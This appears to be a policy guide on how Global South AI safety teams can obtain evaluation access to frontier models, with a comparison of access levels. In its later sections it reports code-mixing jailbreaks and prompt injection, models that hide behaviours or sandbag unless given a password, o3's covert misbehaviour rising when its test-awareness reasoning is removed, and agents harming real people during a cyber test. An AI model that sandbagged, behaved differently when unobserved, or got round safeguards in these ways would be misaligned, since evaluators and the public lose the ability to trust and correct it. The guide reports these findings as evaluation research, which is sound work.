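# How AI safety teams in the Global South can get access to frontier models through evaluation partnerships

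## Who tests frontier models, and who is left out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, that means the latest versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The columnist Lalitagauri Kulkarni uses the term this way in *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (Business Standard, 2026). Developers are the companies that train these models and control access to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

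An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, lists four kinds. Automated assessments run a model through large sets of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce something harmful. Uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with the model's help, and agent evaluations test models that act with some autonomy. None of these leads to a certificate, and Kore and Dhawan note that the British government's testers do not declare any system safe.

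Outsiders can do little of this without the developer's cooperation. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can log, limit or refuse any test question. Before release, outsiders cannot query the model at all unless the developer lets them. After release, a tester who asks for nerve-agent recipes in a thousand slightly different wordings looks just like a malicious customer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources that testing depends on, cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Small changes to a product can also shift its behaviour unpredictably, so testers need to know exactly which version they tested, and usually only the developer can tell them. Most of these limits do not apply to open-weight models, which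 anyone can download and run.

### The first institutes and the first agreements

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies how to test them and assess their risks, and passes information between governments, companies and universities. The institutes' names vary and keep changing. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union does this work inside its AI Office. Most institutes have no direct regulatory power, according to Kore and Dhawan. The EU's is a partial exception because the AI Office also implements the EU's AI Act. An institute that cannot order a company to give it access to a model has to ask for it, as institutes mostly did in the early years.

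Britain was the first to ask for access to frontier models before their release. In April 2023 it set up a taskforce on foundation models, the forerunner of its AI safety institute, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained voluntary promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that many AI companies had not shared their most advanced models before deployment. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to run at least one joint test. By August 2024 the British institute had tested five models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

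In November 2023, the United States announced an AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to them, working closely with its British counterpart.

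Testing before release can change a launch, but the results start to go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model or users find a new way around its safeguards. Continuing access after release matters because it lets testers check the model again.

These first arrangements were between two governments and a handful of companies. No government in Africa, Latin America or developing Asia was a party to any of them.

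### The Network and its members

The institutes began to organise in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024, when it first met in San Francisco, though some accounts date it to the Seoul summit. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's list of Seoul signatories includes Germany and Italy, which have no seats of their own in the Network, but not Kenya.

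In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The American institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting and still takes part. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement.

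No new member appears to have joined the Network since its founding. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written around the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members, and Adan and colleagues also count ten, with Kenya the only African one. India is not a member, and neither is Brazil or any other Latin American country. India's absence is a little odd, since NIST expected the Network's discussions to continue at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, and one of the Network's joint tests covered Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part.

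The number of Network members from the Global South depends on whether Singapore is counted. Singapore is rich by any measure of income, but it belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, and sources disagree on whether it is part of the Global South. Kore and Dhawan mention only Kenya when they discuss the Global South's place in the Network. The narrower count, without Singapore, is more useful for understanding access, because Singapore has led joint tests and run models in them, which puts it in a position much closer to Britain's than to Kenya's.

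Some of what the Network produces is open to everyone. In 2026 it completed its first guidance on best practice, written for third-party evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping comparable records. The French institute published advice on what to test first when time, computing power and access are short. A team in Accra or Lima can use both now, but the joint tests are not open to everyone.

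### Which Global South governments have a team

Kenya has a working AI safety institute in the sense that it has staff, a mandate and published contributions, though not necessarily the ability to carry out a frontier evaluation from start to finish. Adan and colleagues credit it with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, which they did not find in any other African effort they studied. However, they found no public record of the institute having its own computing power. Kenyan staff have contributed to two of the Network's joint tests and built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the second, but there is no documented case of them running the models themselves.

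India's case is less clear because government publications conflict on whether its institute exists yet. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, announced the institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. On 15 February 2026, the government's press office, PIB, still listed the institute among the new institutions that India's AI governance guidelines would create. In March, a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already working on tools and frameworks.

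Later evidence suggests that the institute does not yet formally exist. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026) records that another body on the February list, a coordinating group for AI governance, got its formal order on 13 April, but the institute seems to have taken longer. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Six days later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in New Delhi that the mission had 13 projects in place under its "Safe and Trusted AI" heading and planned to add more after the institute's "formal constitution". Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), which reported the remark, gave no date for the institute's constitution.

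The design probably explains the contradiction. With a hub and spokes, the spokes can start before there is a hub, and an official who looks at 13 running projects may quite naturally say that the institute is working. For a developer or a foreign institute deciding whom to deal with, though, the distinction is a real one. As of October 2026 India had research projects and an announced institute, and on the best available evidence no constituted body that could hold an access agreement in its own name. (The ministry could presumably sign one on its behalf.)

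Funding has also been limited. The mission's five-year budget gives Safe and Trusted AI ₹20.46 crore out of ₹10,371.92 crore, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. A crore is ten million, so this is about 205 million rupees, a little over $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Computing capacity gets more than two hundred times as much. The Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, before any institute was announced, and the committee's table has no separate line for one. Still, the allocation would be small if it had to pay for a standing team of frontier-model testers for five years.

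At the Paris summit in February 2025, Brazil announced that it would establish an institute focused on environmental applications. Kore and Dhawan welcomed this as a step towards wider representation. However, that focus is quite different from testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and the announcement alone does not show that Brazil has a team able to do such testing.

The record contains little about the rest of the Global South, but that is only weak evidence that governments there don't test models. Nigeria, Indonesia and Mexico, for example, are not on the Network's list of members, but someone in those governments may still be testing models. India reached 13 projects without appearing on the list, and a unit inside a communications regulator or a cybersecurity agency in another country could do the same. Each country's capacity therefore has to be checked individually.

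### Access to use and access to evaluate

A government can have permission to use a frontier model in a public service or to defend a network and still be unable to evaluate it. Evaluation requires permission to test the model, including in ways that ordinary terms of service forbid, and to report the results.

On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held it back from general release. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes who had access by mid-May. A few dozen American enterprises could use the model to find and patch holes in their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, the only body outside the United States with access at that point, had tested it under controlled conditions and reported that it could exploit vulnerabilities on its own, in tasks that would take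 human professionals days. The Indian government was still in talks about access.

Those talks could have led to access for using models or access for testing them. Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wants a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States, so that Indian companies and officials can get the most advanced models available. His proposal is largely about use. India could get everything he asks for and still have no right to attack a model's safeguards, see it before launch or publish findings about its failures. A licence to test Mythos, however, would not by itself have fixed the vulnerabilities in Indian banks' systems. Negotiators who ask simply for "access" may well be offered use of a model when they need the right to test it. Governments, as well as developers, can take away either kind of access. In June 2026,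 Business Standard reported, US export controls required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

Evaluators can have several kinds of access to a model. Pre-release access means getting the model before the public does, while the findings can still change the release. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, as any paying customer does. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings to see how it arrived at an answer. With mediated access, another body runs the model or passes on the results. In Kenya's first joint test, for example, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and Kenyan staff annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili.

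These forms of access can be combined, so a team might have pre-release access that is only black-box, or mediated access to a model already on sale. African testers have mostly had the more limited forms. Adan and colleagues looked at five African projects that measured models' capabilities between late 2022 and the end of 2025, and found no documented access to an unreleased version or to the internals of a proprietary model in any of them. Anything those projects learned about a proprietary model came after its developer had decided to release it.

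## Deciding whether frontier access is worth seeking

Better access takes staff time to get and more staff time to use, so a team of five or six people will have to drop other work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the team would find that testers in London or Washington would miss, and on whether anyone would act on the finding.

### What local testers can find

A local team's clearest advantage is language. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Smallpox became syphilis, and gonorrhoea became diabetes. A sentence telling patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics instead said that they had received intravenous insecticides.

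Google Translate made these errors, not a frontier model. The panel took them from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The panel's report gives the examples just after a remark about generative AI and does not name the system, so a reader could easily think a chatbot made the errors. Nigatu and colleagues chose Google Translate because it is public and because earlier research suggested that doctors use it with their patients.

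The researchers translated 1,000 English sentences, half into Amharic and half into Tigrinya. The sentences came from World Health Organization web pages and a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers graded the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the grades. The translations failed to preserve the meaning of 46.6 per cent of the doctor-to-patient sentences and 38.5 per cent of the general health information. One told a patient to put weight on a limb when the original said to put no weight on it. In Amharic, a plan to "wean down" a medication became a plan to cut off breasts. The researchers chose sentences to bring out a wide variety of errors, so 46.6 per cent is not an estimate of the error rate for ordinary sentences.

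A tester who speaks only English can catch some of these errors by translating the output back into English. Nigatu and colleagues chose their sentences partly this way, but they needed people who knew the languages and someone who knew medicine to judge how much harm each error could do.

Safeguards can also fail in languages that developers test less. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) review several experiments from 2025, mostly their own group's. One experiment tested open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families on 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers far more often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the test's low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Low-resource languages can still have many speakers, and Bengali has well over 200 million. The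 review gives no failure rates for this experiment.

The review does give rates for code-mixing, or switching languages within a sentence. Harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in plain English and about 69 per cent of the time in mixed-language versions, with rates above 90 per cent in some Arabic and Hindi cases. This was apparently because the model gave less weight to words such as "violence", which would normally trigger its safeguards, and more to the harmless fragments around them. The weakness also appeared in mixed-language messages written by ordinary users, so people can trigger it unintentionally. But the review doesn't name the models or give the number of prompts behind these figures, so the test is worth repeating before making claims about any particular product.

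All three sets of results concern 2025 systems, so none shows how the late-2026 versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini behave in Tigrinya or in a mixture of Hindi and English. Newer models have overtaken the open-weight versions in the ten-language experiment, and Google may have improved its translator since. The United Nations panel says that current models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages, but it cites a 2024 study and Nigatu and colleagues, who studied translation quality. It also cites recent research suggesting that the performance gap between dominant and under-represented languages is not narrowing. Some of these failures therefore probably remain, but a team should treat that as a hypothesis to test.

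Local testers also know what harm looks like where they live. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money platforms in local languages, which a safeguard built around American bank fraud might well miss. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test covering 11 cultures in which small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still wrote things that annotators from those cultures judged insensitive or harmful. A tester without that background would probably have passed the same answers.

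### Who gains from the test

A country gains evidence about the products its people will use, which helps it buy well and avoid harm. The United Nations panel mentions a national health app whose AI assistant reached 93 per cent diagnostic accuracy in sorting patients, against 85 per cent for a comparable foreign product. A ministry that cannot run such a comparison has to rely on the vendor's claims.

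Developers gain too, because a repair made in English may not work in other languages. In experiments across eight languages, Banerjee and colleagues corrected facts inside a model in English, and the corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A developer that fixes a fault in English and retests only in English could easily believe the fault is gone. Mixed-language attacks matter even to a developer with few customers in India, since anyone with a dictionary can write one. Developers have already promised to test more across languages, and they need native speakers to do it properly.

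Evaluation results also help other countries where the language is spoken. A result in Tigrinya is as useful in Asmara as in Mekelle, and a result in Swahili is useful across much of East Africa. Rich countries benefit too. The doctor-to-patient sentences that Google Translate mistranslated came from Boston, and a hospital there that gives an Amharic speaker machine-translated discharge instructions runs the same risk as a clinic in Addis Ababa. A team can point to these shared benefits when it asks others for money or staff. But a small country that does the work alone pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

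### The case for working on something else

There are good reasons to test in local languages, but two publications from July 2026 give strong reasons to think that a small team shouldn't put frontier models first.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a biological or cyber attack. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and from the society around it. For example, a lender's scoring software may shut out informal workers, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, accepts that model risks deserve attention. But she points out that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still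 do harm when an institution deploys it elsewhere.

She adds that the usual safety instruments depend on working courts, well-resourced data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. In a country without these, a developer's transparency report may have no consequences.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, it found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years. It argues that the systems that allocate welfare, health care and farm credit escape scrutiny because they fall outside the mandates of the AI safety institutes and no other body is responsible for checking them.

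The paper's most telling case is a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children every month for their risk of being removed from their families into a protection programme. Eticas, the auditing organisation that published the paper, examined the system in 2019 and 2020. The system's developers reported a high score, 0.94, on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. But the state removed only about three children in every 1,000, and ranking the other 997 correctly pushes the score up. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed roughly one in four of the children whom the state removed. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left them out of the training data.

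Evaluating a frontier model would not have uncovered any of this. The auditors needed the ministry's records and got them because the institution that had funded the system pressed for an audit. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases, but the state refused access. A government team may find it easier to get access from its own ministries than from a company in San Francisco. The people those ministries score also cannot choose another provider.

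The numbers of people involved support the same conclusion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use at probably below 10 per cent of the population across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, whereas a government system can score people who have never used a chatbot.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate their case in places. They say the institutes are concerned only with frontier dangers such as biological and cyber risk, loss of control and election interference, but the Network's joint tests have also covered Kiswahili and everyday fraud. They also attribute the *International AI Safety Report* to the Network, but an independent team wrote it under a mandate from the 2023 Bletchley summit. The paper recommends that funders require more audits, which Eticas carries out.

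The International AI Safety Report narrowed its 2026 edition to risks at the frontier. It dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left such concerns to other bodies, including the UN panel. A team that has not yet settled its mandate, as in India, can include deployed public systems from the start rather than copy Britain's mandate.

Orembo wants African institutions to have the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, and she regards staying outside the Network as a missed chance to test foreign models. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) propose a regional institute and an early warning system with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in more than 25 African languages. Only 26.8 per cent of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.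 Their plan requires at least black-box access to whatever models Africans use, because the benchmarks have to be run on those models.

Segun and colleagues also give a reason not to wait until more people use these products. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election. The accounts belonged to a self-described youth organisation, which had used the model to write comments on its own social media posts. Voters could read those comments without using ChatGPT themselves, so low adoption only partly protects a country from frontier models.

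The two kinds of risk also overlap more than Orembo's division suggests. She counts language failures as deployment risks, but a tester who has only the model and a native speaker can find many of them. That tester cannot find out whether a nurse checks the translation before the patient leaves, or whether the patient has anyone to complain to. The United Nations panel says evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. On that view, testing the model is one part of the job, and often the part a small team can do most cheaply.

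Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Eticas's assessment of a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The chatbot's developers had checked its answers carefully against approved sources, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone tries to take control of a model by slipping instructions into the text it reads. It was also unclear who would answer for bad advice, since several organisations supplied the data, models and services. A test of the underlying model could have shown how vulnerable it was to injected instructions, but only an examination of the whole service would have revealed that responsibility was unclear.

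On this evidence, a team with few staff should normally start with the systems its government runs and with tools anyone can use. That work needs no permission from abroad and often finds faults. Eticas found material problems in each of 13 systems it assessed across Africa and Asia-Pacific, even though these assessments were lighter than full audits. Frontier access is worth the effort when a particular decision depends on it.

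### A test to apply before asking

Before approaching a developer, the team should write down which decision the evaluation would change, who would make that decision, and whether they need results from a frontier model to make it. If the team cannot name a decision, it should probably work on something else.

The decision-maker should also agree beforehand to receive the findings and to say what will happen to them. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Six years later, the auditors could not say whether anyone had adopted any of the recommendations.

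**A case where frontier access is needed.** Suppose a central bank is deciding whether to make commercial banks fix known software flaws within days instead of weeks. Compliance would be expensive, and the central bank wants to know how soon attackers could use AI to exploit those flaws.

Testing an older model would give false reassurance about what frontier models can do. The United Nations panel cites CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. The preview models that developers were withholding from the public in 2026 succeeded on 83.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66.6 per cent for the previous generation and 22.6 per cent for the best systems of a year earlier. A team that tested the previous generation would see about twice as many failures as it would with the restricted models.

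British test results would help by showing what such a model can do in general, but they would not show whether it can break into a payment system that a local firm wrote and no foreign tester has seen. To find that out, the team, or another body acting for it, has to run the restricted model against a copy of the system. This is a good reason to seek access for evaluation. But if the central bank has already decided to shorten the deadline, the evaluation would not affect that decision, and the banks would benefit more from permission to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

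Some evaluations don't require frontier access. For example, a health ministry may be deciding whether clinics can use Google Translate for discharge instructions in Tigrinya. The tool is public, so the team can test it without an agreement with Google. Nigatu and colleagues have already done most of the testing, including whether some simple precaution would make the tool safe enough, which a ministry would ask next.

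They tried two precautions. One was to have a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, rewrite each English sentence more plainly before translation. The other was to translate into Arabic first, because Arabic is related to Amharic and Tigrinya and Google handles it much better. Both reduced the number of life-threatening errors in doctor-to-patient sentences, but neither eliminated them. With either precaution, "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Going through Arabic cut the share of high-risk translations in Tigrinya by 6.8 percentage points. Rewriting cut it by 3.6 points in Amharic, but sometimes added details the doctor hadn't given. For example, one sentence mentioned a "stump" without saying which limb, and the patient's version referred to what was left of a hand.

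The ministry could reasonably forbid unchecked use on these findings alone. If it wants newer evidence, the team can repeat the exercise on the current version of Google Translate with a few native speakers and a doctor. If a vendor later offers the ministry a chatbot built on a frontier model that is already on sale, the team can test that model on the same kinds of sentences through an ordinary paid account.

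## Matching the access to the test

Once a team has found a decision worth informing, it has to work out exactly what to ask for. The central bank's testers, for example, need the restricted model without the filters that would make it refuse, and they need to keep the logs. They don't need the model's training data. If they ask specifically for the unfiltered model and permission to keep the logs, the developer can work out the risk and cost of each without first having to find out what they mean by "white-box access", a term researchers use in several ways.

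### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists options for such requests. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, since a tester can have plenty of one and very little of another. The paper is partly a response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice.

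A helpful-only model is a version the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, and activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Charnock and colleagues group these items into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below it.

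| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only version; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; filter responses | Full activations and other internal values; custom training methods; direct access to the filters |
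| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model; its tools; topics in the training data; statements about internal test results; filter performance | Internal test methods; settings and tool connections | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
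| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the results |

AL1 lets testers find dangerous abilities before release while the model stays on the developer's servers. With the helpful-only version, they can also see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The main danger is that a dishonest tester could use that version for a real attack. The developer also has to assign staff to the test and may have to delay the release.

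A team that asks for AL1, the "minimal" level, is asking for much more access than ordinary customers get or some official testers have had. In 2025, Britain's institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AL2 gives more reliable measurements because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, and log-probabilities let testers estimate a failure rate from fewer answers. But log-probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, and a leaked record of how testers got past the filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, using secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements. Parts of this have a precedent, as UK AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But that example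 covers only two companies and one of the best-funded institutes in the world, so a new team may not get the same terms.

AL3 probably gives the most accurate results, but it also carries the most risk for the developer, because someone with full access to a model's internal values might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Keeping the model on the developer's servers, or testing on the developer's premises, reduces that risk but takes more of the developer's staff time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

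More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Log-probabilities help a team with little time, because they let it reach the same precision with fewer answers. A large set of internal reports doesn't help that team much, because nobody will have time to read them. Even extensive documentation won't reliably reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) to testers who can only send the model questions.

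Access-level labels are less useful than lists of what each level includes, because papers define the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues treat fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access. An influential 2024 paper by Casper, Kolt and colleagues called it white-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it, along with helpful-only models, as "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, with no view of the model's internals. Even AL1 is ambiguous, because Charnock and colleagues describe its testers as short of time but give them the same 20 business days as at AL2. A request should therefore list each item needed and the part of the test that needs it, and either omit the level or put it in brackets.

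### How thin access hides problems

A false negative is a test result that misses a danger the model poses. Refusals are the simplest cause. A model that declines to write an exploit may lack the ability, or it may have been trained to refuse, and an outside tester may not be able to tell which.

A team testing a public product may not be testing the model it thinks it is. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a team testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks would presumably trigger it far more often, and could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, was the same underlying model as Fable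 5 with some of those safeguards lifted.

Lack of time also causes false negatives. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones, adapt old ones or rerun ones that broke. This is worse for teams working in Hausa or Quechua, which have fewer ready-made tests than English does.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to be able to do more than query a model. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models relied almost entirely on sending prompts and reading the answers. There are so many possible inputs that auditors working this way have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss rare failures. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. The paper compares this to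 judging software without being able to read or modify its source code.

Later the same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Such access exposes less of the developer's property than deeper access does, lets auditors use the same method on any model, and tests what the system does in practice. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both treat black-box access as useful and accept that some audits need more.

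Later experiments have complicated the argument. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator then had ten guesses per attempt to work out what each model was hiding. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which was a black-box one. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that looked inside the model did worse than this, and one meant to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

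So better questions helped more than deeper access. But most of the gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and it largely disappeared on models that had learned it from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. The best tools also need features that many public products lack, such as raw text completion or prefilling, where the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. Neither is on the AL1 list, so a team that wants them has to ask for them specifically.

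Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the British institute and its partners. One group prepared five models, two of which scored badly on purpose unless a prompt contained a password. A second group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two. They could question the models and examine their activations, but not train them, and they classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two correctly.

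Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why the testers still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. But a safety team mostly wants to know how capable a model is, and for that purpose being able to fine-tune was more useful than seeing the activations. Models with a built-in password may, however, be easier to unlock than a model whose underperformance wasn't deliberately built in.

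The chain of thought also matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases in clinical questions and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). When the reasoning did not mention the bias, auditors with only black-box tools tended to miss it.

Newer models can also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview and found signs of such awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, but the model mentioned it in writing at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. Apollo Research concludes that testers looking for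 deception need access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It does this testing for a living and would benefit from the access, but the figures are hard to dismiss.

On this evidence, the 2024 claim is right about hidden behaviour and the upper limit of what a model can do, but too strong for many everyday failures. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a public product has proved that the product gives dangerous answers, and seeing the model's internals would not strengthen that proof. Black-box testing is much weaker when it finds nothing. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, summarises a discussion that similarly concluded that access has to deepen for advanced models but stay proportionate to the purpose of each test.

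### What four common tests need

The public product is usually enough to test for harmful answers in a local language, and it is the right thing to test because people will use it with its safeguards on. A helpful-only model would show what the system could say in Amharic if nobody had trained it to refuse, but a health ministry doesn't need to know that. The team should test the same version that the ministry would buy, because a chat application may add filters and instructions to the underlying model. The team mainly needs the developer's permission to send harmful prompts and a record of which version answered them.

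This test can be run after release, but some people will then encounter failures before the test finds them, and the developer may be slower to fix a product it has already launched. If the testers could switch the filters off, they could tell whether the filter or the model had failed. That would help the developer fix the problem, but the ministry doesn't need it to make its decision.

To test whether an AI agent will run a mobile-money scam in Kiswahili, a team has to give it something to act on, such as a messaging tool, a mock payment service and invented victims. The public product is enough to show whether an ordinary scammer could get help from it today. To learn what a scammer could do after getting round the safeguards, the team needs the filters off and preferably the helpful-only version. The team also needs to know what software and tools the developer puts around the model,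 because these can change an agent's performance considerably even when the model stays the same.

Pre-release access is worth requesting here if the developer is willing to change the safeguards in response to the results. Otherwise the team can test after launch, though scammers will be able to use the model before the team has tested it.

Agents can do harm during the test itself. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) follows up on an incident, reported in August, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs as they happened. If this can happen to one of the world's largest evaluation teams, a team of six should keep its fraud agents off the internet and have someone watching who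 can stop them.

Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards requires more than the public product, because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* quotes the British institute's 2024 request for a helpful-only version alongside the normal one, which AL1 now includes. It makes sense to add fine-tuning when missing a dangerous capability would have serious consequences, or when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

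This test must come before release if the result is supposed to affect the launch. But few governments in the Global South have any say over a launch in California, and they more often need to decide how fast to prepare. They can still use a result that arrives a month after release to set a patching deadline. They lose a month of warning, though, which may matter a lot if attackers have the model too.

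The central bank could then keep its request short. It would ask for access to the restricted model, with its cyber filters off, through a secure interface for 20 business days. It would specify one fixed version, the raw chain of thought, the usual agent tools and complete logs, and state that the tests will run only against an isolated copy of the payment system. Nearly all of this falls within AL1.

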